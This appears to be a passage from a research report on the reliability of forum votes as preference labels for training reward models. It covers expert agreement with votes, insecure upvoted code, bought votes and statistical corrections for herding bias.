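*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, published in October 2026, measures how much of such a preference people can put into words. The researchers first predicted votes with written criteria that a language model applied to each text, along with checks that a computer program could run. They then trained a full model directly on the texts and votes. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a high-scoring text above a low-scoring one. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that criteria capture is

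$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For votes on WritingPrompts stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, a share of 57%. The share was about 85% for votes on Reddit's Jokes forum, where two of the strongest criteria were whether people would want to share the joke and whether it misdirected the audience before a reveal.

Some of the remaining 43% for stories may be unrelated to taste. As the researchers corrected for more spurious signals, such as clues to when someone posted a story, the full model's AUC fell toward 0.73. At that AUC, the criteria would capture about 72% of the predictable preference.

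Across the fields studied, the preferences behind community votes were harder to put into words than those behind prizes and other expert selections. For creative writing, written criteria captured all of the predictable preference in experts' best-of lists. Criteria also tended to miss more when more people were judging.

To find out what the criteria missed, two annotators examined texts that scored highly with the full model but not on the criteria. These texts often had clear writing, a twist or a novel idea. If those qualities explain the full model's high ratings, votes contain useful information that a written rubric leaves out. That would be a good reason to train on story votes even when a developer could write detailed criteria.

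### Do experts agree with the votes?

Readers can judge whether they enjoyed a story but may not know whether an explanation of blood clots is correct. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to compare answers to questions from ExplainLikeImFive and AskHistorians. In 65 of the pairs, both answers came from Reddit, and one had many more upvotes than the other.

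On average across the fields, the experts chose the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time. The last column of the table estimates how often two experts in a field agreed. This estimate converts the study's agreement statistic into a percentage by assuming that experts chose each option equally often, and it also covers pairs of answers in which one came from an AI.

| Field | Experts | Reddit pairs | Experts chose the more upvoted answer | Agreement between experts |
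|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% | About 83% |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 77% | About 76% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% | Not measured |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% | About 70% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% | Not measured |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% | About 75% |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 40% | Not measured |

In history and biology, the votes matched an expert's choice about as often as another expert would have. In physics, they matched it no more often than a coin toss would. With only 65 pairs in total, chance could move even the overall agreement rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The samples for each field are smaller still, so the ranking of the fields is unreliable.

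The experts' reasons help explain the disagreements. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd-workers in an earlier study. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd-workers 20 times. Experts were also twice as likely to base their decision on completeness, while the crowd-workers gave more weight to conciseness and specific details. Both groups valued answers that were easy to follow.

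Forum readers are closer to the crowd-workers than to the experts in how long they spend judging an answer. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and few people spend that long before voting. If readers systematically overlook what an answer leaves out because it is easy to follow, more votes will not correct the label.

An answer with many upvotes also isn't necessarily the best one available. In a separate set of comparisons, the same experts preferred answers from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is weak by 2026 standards, to highly upvoted Reddit answers 61.8% of the time.

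Even in mathematics, where standards are more objective, correctness may not decide which answers people prefer. On Stack Exchange's mathematics site, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* found that programs for checking formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as a clear argument without gaps, reached about 0.65. The programs may have predicted poorly because most of the competing answers were correct, so askers chose between them on clarity. Programs also cannot yet check every informal proof in a forum post.

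### High scores for insecure code

Programmers can often test an answer by running it, which should make their votes more reliable, though code that runs correctly can still be easy to attack. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers with Java security code and classified 785 as secure and 644 as insecure.

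The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. But a rank-based test found no significant difference (p = 0.97), so a minority of very popular insecure answers probably produced the gap. Threads with insecure answers also had nearly twice as many views. These results suggest that scores were no guide to security, but they don't establish that voters preferred insecure code.

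Two other signals of quality did no better. Of the 536 answers that askers had accepted, 45% were insecure, the same proportion as in the whole sample. Among answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure.

In one of the researchers' examples, a program refuses to connect to a server because it cannot verify the server's security certificate. One popular solution makes the program trust every certificate. The error disappears, so the person who asked has good reason to upvote, but an attacker can now impersonate the server. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers used code of this kind, and 25 of the 32 had no warning in the answer or its comments.

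Other answers became insecure only after people had voted on them. In 2011 and 2012, researchers showed that some widely used security methods were broken, but answers that recommended them kept their earlier upvotes.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found that insecure answers with a security warning scored higher than those without one. Readers may appreciate the warning, or popular answers may attract more people who notice the problem. In either case, a reward model trained on the score alone could learn to favour the insecure code.

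Neither study shows how often votes mislabel a preference pair, because both compared answers across different questions. A developer who uses Stack Overflow votes would need to know how often an insecure answer gets more votes than a secure one in the same thread.

### Bought votes and automated accounts

Some votes don't express anyone's opinion of the text. PPC Land (2026) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that the site revokes 2 million inauthentic votes a day. Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Dataconomy, and announced in 2025 that it would require some users to verify that they are human. These figures cover only what Reddit detects, so they don't show how many inauthentic votes remain.

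Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a seller offering upvotes for 2 cents each. At that price, twenty upvotes would cost 40 cents, and many comments never receive that many genuine votes.

Chatbots now quote forums, which gives companies a new reason to manipulate them. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes a case on the biohackers subreddit, where people discuss supplements and longevity. In May 2026, its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these treatments had been planting posts for AI systems to find.

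Reddit said its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Reddit attributed the rise in detected spam mainly to better tools, so the figure isn't evidence that manipulation increased.

These marketers want chatbots to find their posts in a search, and there is no sign that they are targeting reward models. But anyone who builds a preference dataset from the same threads will collect the votes they bought. This noise would be systematic, because bought votes favour texts that recommend particular products. A reward model could learn to give higher scores to brand names or to the tone of a satisfied customer. Revoking the bought votes later would only partly fix the labels, since other readers may already have been influenced to vote the same way.

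Older datasets should contain less of this kind of marketing. ComPRed, for example, uses an archive from April 2023, when fewer people were asking chatbots for recommendations.

Moltbook, a forum whose users are AI agents, shows what can happen when software does all the voting. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 97.3% of its comments had no upvotes, and the agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Upvotes had almost no correlation with the length of a text (0.06) and a moderate correlation with the number of comments on it (0.32). The agents' regular instructions were to comment, with no explicit instruction to vote. Votes from Reddit bots would look different because operators create those bots to promote something, but the votes would still depend on instructions rather than a reader's judgment.

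### Problems with paid labels

Paid comparisons are not reliable enough to be a standard for dismissing votes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where the same annotator had rated very similar material more than once. PluriHarms is a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

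One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm, then rated a reworded version 0. The researchers conclude that the first annotator had no real opinion about a routine greeting, and that the second reacted to the wording of the request instead of its meaning.

The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so these inconsistencies did not cancel out. Excluding the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also have changed some close verdicts, and the researchers say it is unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

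Paid annotators may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), most of the annotators who compared answers to ExplainLikeImFive questions were computer science students. They took about two minutes per pair and often didn't know the subject.

Forum voters choose to read about the subject, and nobody makes them vote. Someone with no opinion about an exchange of greetings can scroll past it, whereas a paid annotator has to enter a number. Forum votes should therefore include fewer ratings from people with no opinion, though the voters may still be wrong.

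Voluntary, private votes can also be unsuitable training labels. LMArena's visitors choose between two responses without seeing how others voted, so herding can't explain their strong dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues found that these visitors often preferred an unsafe answer to a correct refusal. The researchers reversed the labels of 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels and 25% for random guessing.

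The main advantage of paid labels is that a developer can investigate and improve them. The developer can repeat a question to check whether an annotator is consistent, clarify the instructions, or hire an expert. A developer can't ask the people who voted on an old Reddit thread what they meant.

### When a vote is a fair measure

Votes are most trustworthy when readers can observe the quality in question before they vote and have a reason to care about it. Readers know whether a joke made them laugh, a story held their attention or an explanation was easy to follow. A programmer who has run the code in an answer knows whether the error went away. For judging qualities like these, forum votes may be better than ratings from paid annotators who have no interest in the subject.

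Votes are also a fair measure of what a particular community likes. A developer who wants to predict which answers will do well on a cooking forum should use that forum's votes, including votes for jokes. Herding would still matter for learning what members would prefer without seeing each other's votes, but it would matter less for only predicting future scores on the same site.

Votes are at best weak evidence about facts that most voters cannot check. Someone who upvotes a legal answer rarely learns whether it would hold up in court, and someone who upvotes encryption code rarely learns whether an attacker could break it. Votes can still help a reward model learn what a clear answer looks like in these fields, but the developer needs expert judgments or tests to tell whether an answer is right.

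The experts' agreement with history and biology votes suggests that the boundary is not always obvious from the subject. A developer could check a forum directly by asking experts to judge a random sample of its pairs without seeing the scores. With 400 pairs, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. One judgment per pair would cost $1,300 at the $3.25 per judgment that Xu and colleagues paid.

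## Methods for correcting votes for herding

Asking experts to judge a sample of pairs shows how often the votes are wrong, but it doesn't fix the labels outside the sample. Statistical corrections are meant to fix those labels. They use each answer's vote trajectory to estimate how people would have voted without the influence of its earlier votes or its place on the page.

### The Chinese Voting Process

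*Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) introduced the Chinese Voting Process, a model named after the Chinese Restaurant Process. In that earlier statistical model, new customers tend to join tables where many people already sit.

The model divides voting into two steps. A visitor first picks an answer to vote on or writes a new one. The chance of picking an existing answer at rank $D$ is proportional to

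$$\left(\frac{1}{1+D}\right)^{\tau}$$

where a larger $\tau$ means that votes are more concentrated at the top of the page. The visitor then votes up or down. The probability of an upvote depends on the answer's quality, its relative length, and how its earlier votes split between positive and negative.

The researchers cannot observe an answer's quality directly, so they estimate it by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. They penalize large values because an answer with only upvotes would otherwise get an infinite quality estimate.

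As in reward model training, a surprising result moves the estimate more than an expected one, so a vote against the majority counts for more than a vote with it. If the model predicts a 73% chance of an upvote after three straight upvotes, another upvote raises the quality estimate by 0.27, while a downvote lowers it by 0.73.

The model in *Beyond Exchangeability* (2016) doesn't use the order of votes directly, as a reviewer pointed out in the paper's NIPS reviews. For an answer with three upvotes and one downvote, the prediction for the next vote is the same regardless of the order in which they were cast. Order matters only because it determines how the earlier votes were split each time someone voted.

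Lee and colleagues fitted the model to reviews of 363 Amazon products and answers from 82 Stack Exchange forums. To check the quality estimates, they used software to rate the tone of comments on each answer. Tone followed a straight line more closely when they ordered answers by estimated quality (average residual 0.012) than by display rank (0.028). Comments became steadily more positive as estimated quality rose, but each point in their Stack Overflow plot averages about 1,000 answers, so the result does not show that the model can reliably order two individual answers.

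### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

The Chinese Voting Process uses rank to predict which answer gets a vote, but not whether the vote is positive. In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee added rank to the equation that predicts whether a vote is positive.

For each vote, their method needs four facts: whether it was an upvote or a downvote, the answer's rank at the time, the share of the answer's earlier votes that were positive, and the answer's length relative to the others. The researchers replay each question's votes in order to reconstruct the ranks and shares. They then estimate a quality for each answer, a preference for length on each question, and the effects of rank and earlier votes across the community.

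The researchers then estimate how people would have voted in other circumstances. They hold the answer's estimated quality fixed, put different ranks and earlier votes into the equation, and average the predicted upvote probabilities, weighting each combination by how often it occurs across the community's questions. They then add up these averages over the voting steps.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 0.4, rank and earlier votes each have a coefficient of 1, and length has no effect. The answer's upvote probability is 86% at rank 1 when 90% of earlier votes were positive, and 76% at rank 3 when earlier votes were evenly split. If these are the only two situations and are equally common, its adjusted probability is the average, 81%. An answer with a quality of 0.6 has an adjusted probability of 84%, whatever rank it actually held.

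When two equally long answers are averaged over the same situations, the one with the higher estimated quality always ranks higher. A preference pair records only this order, so most of its correction happens when the researchers fit the equation.

### Three upvotes, then three downvotes

Both papers test their models on two answers with a net score of zero. Answer A gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while answer B gets alternating upvotes and downvotes.

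The table uses invented coefficients to show why the estimates differ. The predicted upvote probability is 50% after an even split and 73% after only upvotes. The table starts with the second vote because an answer's first vote has no earlier votes to compare it with, so the researchers drop it.

| Vote | A: earlier votes positive | A: vote and its push | B: earlier votes positive | B: vote and its push |
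|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Up, +0.27 | 100% | Down, −0.73 |
| 3 | 100% | Up, +0.27 | 50% | Up, +0.50 |
| 4 | 100% | Down, −0.73 | 67% | Down, −0.58 |
| 5 | 75% | Down, −0.62 | 50% | Up, +0.50 |
| 6 | 60% | Down, −0.55 | 60% | Down, −0.55 |

The pushes add up to about −1.4 for A and −0.9 for B. A's downvotes count for more than its upvotes because they went against a majority, whereas the upvotes agreed with earlier ones and so count for little.

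In the actual test, Liu and colleagues estimate a quality of −0.146 for A and −0.118 for B. The Chinese Voting Process gives −0.175 and −0.166. All four numbers are negative mainly because the dropped vote was an upvote, which leaves two upvotes and three downvotes. Only the difference between A and B comes from the correction, and even the larger gap, 0.028, changes the probability of an upvote by at most 0.7 percentage points.

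A similar test of position compares three upvotes at rank 1 with three at rank 2. The answer at rank 2 gets the higher estimate, 0.486 against 0.466. With three downvotes each, the answer at rank 2 gets the lower estimate, −0.486 against −0.467. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method gives more weight to votes at lower ranks. On a real site where a high position attracts upvotes, that should hold for upvotes, but downvotes would be less surprising at a low rank and should count for less. The test gives the opposite result for downvotes because it had only downvotes from which to estimate the effect of rank.

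### Results on Stack Exchange

Liu and colleagues had no direct measure of answer quality in the 120 Stack Exchange communities they studied, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each answer's helpfulness and the tone of its comments. They compared these ratings with three rankings of the answers to each question.

The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings for six communities. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

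| Community | Raw score | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| React questions on Stack Overflow | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Code Golf's meta site | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

On the politics site, the raw scores put about 54% of pairs in the same order as GPT-4o, and the corrected ranking about 63%, ignoring ties. That gain is useful for anyone making preference pairs, but more than a third of the pairs would still be in the opposite order from GPT-4o's.

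The new method correlated more strongly with helpfulness than both rivals did in 75% of the 120 communities, and more strongly with the tone of comments in 74%. Raw scores did at least as well as the corrected ranking in about a fifth of communities. They did better on both measures on Code Golf's meta site, although according to the paper's text, the new method matched comment tone best in all eight communities reported in detail.

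The researchers also tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew each answer's quality. On data resembling the politics site, the correlation with true quality was 0.38 for raw scores, 0.48 for the Chinese Voting Process and 0.49 for the new method. Since they generated the votes with the new method's equation, the test shows only that the method works when that equation is correct.

### Problems with the comparison

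GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings are not independent of the comments. The prompt included the comments, instructed the model to consider them, and requested ratings of helpfulness and comment tone together. The helpfulness results therefore partly repeat the comment tone results.

Comments are also an uncertain guide to quality. Commenters could see the answer's score, so herding may have influenced the comments too, which would favour raw scores. But a popular answer has more readers who may point out small mistakes, so its comments could be more critical than those on a worse answer that few people read. This would count against raw scores.

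The study also does not compare its corrected estimates with a simpler method, such as Reddit's "best" order, which uses the share of upvotes without correcting for herding. Raw scores depend heavily on how many people voted, while the corrected estimates depend more on how the votes split, so some of the improvement might come from this difference alone.

### Unmeasured causes

The method controls for an answer's length and makes the strong assumption that nothing else affects both the answer's circumstances (its rank and earlier votes) and the next vote.

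An author's reputation can violate this assumption. Dev and colleagues found that badges attract votes. A gold badge could attract early upvotes that raise an answer's rank, and it could also attract later upvotes. The model doesn't include badges, so it would attribute their effect to the answer's quality, its rank or herding.

An answer's quality also affects both its early and later votes. The model accounts for this by giving each answer its own quality value, but it often has to estimate that value from only a few votes. The penalty then pulls the estimate toward zero, so the model may attribute some of a good answer's later upvotes to its earlier ones. It would then overestimate herding and underrate answers that deserved their lead.

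An author can also correct an error after an answer has received ten votes, so later voters judge a better text. A link from another site can bring in a group of sympathetic voters.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed relevant factors and that they lack data on people who read an answer without voting. Adding author reputation would be a practical improvement, since Stack Exchange publishes information about users and their badges.

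### Are the vote records good enough?

Both models require the order of votes. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) describes the files of votes, posts, comments and edits that Stack Exchange releases. But the public data gives only the day of each vote, according to an answer to *In question/timeline api all votes have the same timestamp*. A comment there explains that exact times could help people work out who voted.

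This seriously limits the study of herding, because an answer's first few votes may all arrive on the same day. If the six votes in the example did, their dates would not distinguish answer A from answer B. Vote record numbers may help if the site assigns them in order of arrival.

Developers also have to consider the terms of access, because users who download a file from Stack Exchange must confirm that they don't intend to use it to train large language models, according to Stack Exchange's *Data dumps*. A community copy, *Stack Exchange data dump*, is available under Creative Commons licences. In a discussion listed under Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [data-dump]*, users have complained about fabricated entries in recent files of posts, so researchers should check the data first.

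Reddit doesn't release dated votes, so neither correction can be applied to old Reddit threads. For new threads, a researcher with permission could record scores at regular intervals. Lee and colleagues used daily snapshots for their Amazon data. Snapshots of Reddit scores would show how a lead grew, but not the order of votes between two snapshots.

### Weighting votes by exposure

A simpler correction gives more weight to votes on answers that fewer people saw. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses this approach, called inverse propensity weighting, to learn rankings from users' behaviour. If $N$ people open a thread, an answer's estimated net votes per reader are

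$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{v_i}{e_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and $e_i$ is the probability that a visitor saw the answer at the rank it held when the vote arrived.

Suppose 1,000 people open a thread. The top answer, seen by 80% of them, gets 40 net votes, and the third answer, seen by 20%, gets 15. Dividing each answer's net votes by the share of people who saw it gives 50 and 75, so the third answer moves ahead.

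The weights can also magnify careless votes. If only 2% of visitors see an answer, each vote on it counts as 50. Exposure weighting doesn't correct for herding either, since an upvote from someone who followed the score gets the same weight as an independent one.

The main obstacle is measuring exposure. Stack Exchange publishes how many people viewed each question, but not how many read each answer. Stanford's Reddit data have no view counts for comments. A researcher could estimate exposure from the ranks at which votes arrive, as the Chinese Voting Process does. But answers at the top also get more votes because they are better, so such estimates would probably exaggerate the effect of position.

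A site's owner can measure exposure more directly. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) reports experiments on an e-commerce platform, where correcting for position bias made visibility more even across products without reducing user engagement or hurting financial results. Forum owners might also be able to reduce position bias without driving readers away, although people choose products for different reasons than they upvote answers.

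### Hidden scores and random order

Forums could also prevent the bias instead of correcting it later. Dev and colleagues suggest hiding scores and other signals until a person has voted, or delaying the vote. A forum that hides scores would also need to show answers in random order, since a list sorted by score still reveals which ones are popular.

Even this would not make the voters a random sample of readers. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) distinguishes bias caused by what a platform shows from bias caused by users' own choices, and notes that random recommendations remove only the first kind. People with strong opinions may still vote more often.

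Showing answers in random order also makes a site less useful, so a forum might do this for only 5% of visitors and record their votes separately. If 10,000 people view a thread and 0.25% of them vote, the rate Glenski and colleagues estimated for Reddit, the 500 visitors who see the random page would cast about one vote, which is too few to rank the thread's answers. But over many threads, the forum could use these votes to measure how much rank and visible scores affect voting. Those measurements could replace assumptions in a statistical correction.

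Only the sites can run such a trial, and neither Reddit nor Stack Exchange appears to release votes of this kind. Reddit's moderators can hide new scores, but Stanford's data don't show which votes people cast while a score was hidden.

### Blind relabelling

Developers can have people judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the scores. This method requires only the text and the original label, not the vote history, so it works for both Reddit and Stack Exchange. Developers should also remove dates and authors' names, and randomize which answer appears first.

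Dev and colleagues describe a study in which Glenski and colleagues used an online game called GuessTheKarma. Players judged 400 pairs of images without seeing the images' scores or ranking. Reddit scores were poor predictors of the players' preferences.

Raters make mistakes too, so their disagreement with the labels overstates the error rate. Let $a$ be the probability that a rater picks the answer that most independent voters would prefer, and $G$ the share of pairs on which rater and label agree. If raters and labels err independently, the share of correct labels is

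$$c = \frac{G + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

If raters are right 80% of the time and agree with 62% of the labels, about 70% of the labels are correct. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on that 70% is about 5 percentage points. Developers can estimate rater accuracy by giving the same pairs to two raters, who should agree 68% of the time if each is right 80% of the time.

Raters and voters may struggle with the same pairs, so their errors won't be fully independent. The error rate also includes errors from chance and position bias. To isolate herding, a developer could show the scores to a random half of the raters and measure how much more often they choose the higher-scoring answer than the other raters do.

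Errors are probably more common in pairs with similar scores, so the sample should cover small and large score gaps separately. The developer can then drop the groups with the most errors or give them less weight in training.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a reward model trained on forum votes corrected for herding. Liu and colleagues improve the ranking of answers but do not train a reward model, and researchers who correct reward models have worked on other kinds of bias.

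*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its method, ImplicitRM, trains reward models on signals such as whether a user copied a response. A user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it or had no reason to copy it, so ImplicitRM estimates both the user's preference and the probability that the user acts on it.

ImplicitRM was tested on existing preference datasets with some of the positive labels hidden. On a safety dataset, its reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 59% for inverse propensity weighting, a simpler correction, and 55% for treating every missing action as a dislike. On a helpfulness dataset, ImplicitRM explained 31% of the variation, while inverse propensity weighting explained 6%, less than the 12% explained with no correction. Language models trained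 with ImplicitRM's rewards also scored higher on three safety tests.

These results suggest that correcting biased feedback can improve both a reward model and the language model trained with it. But the simulated users did not see one another's choices, so the study does not test a correction for herding. Separating users' preferences from their actions is also difficult. If users copy 20% of responses of some type, the copying rate alone can't show whether they like 40% of them and copy half of those, or like 80% and copy a quarter of those.

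In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues also train reward models on feedback from ordinary use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives a preference pair less influence on training when the chosen response seems to have won because of a bias. It uses simulated annotators, but a developer could apply the same idea to forum pairs whose winner had a suspicious early lead.

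Researchers could test the correction directly by labeling the same pairs of Stack Exchange answers in three ways: by raw score, share of upvotes, and corrected quality. They would train identical reward models on each set of labels, repeating the training several times to allow for chance. They should also train on a fourth set, reversing as many raw labels as the correction does but choosing them at random, to show whether it matters which labels change.

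The researchers would then compare the models on new questions, replacing forum scores with blind judgments by people who know the subject. If two models disagree on 15% of test pairs, about 3,000 pairs would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy. One judgment per pair would cost about $10,000 at the rate Xu and colleagues paid.

The correction could also be tested on a distortion of known size. A forum could give an early upvote to randomly chosen new answers, as Muchnik and colleagues did with comments. Before correction, those answers should end with higher scores on average than the others. If the correction works, the two groups should have the same average estimated quality, because the upvoted answers were chosen at random.
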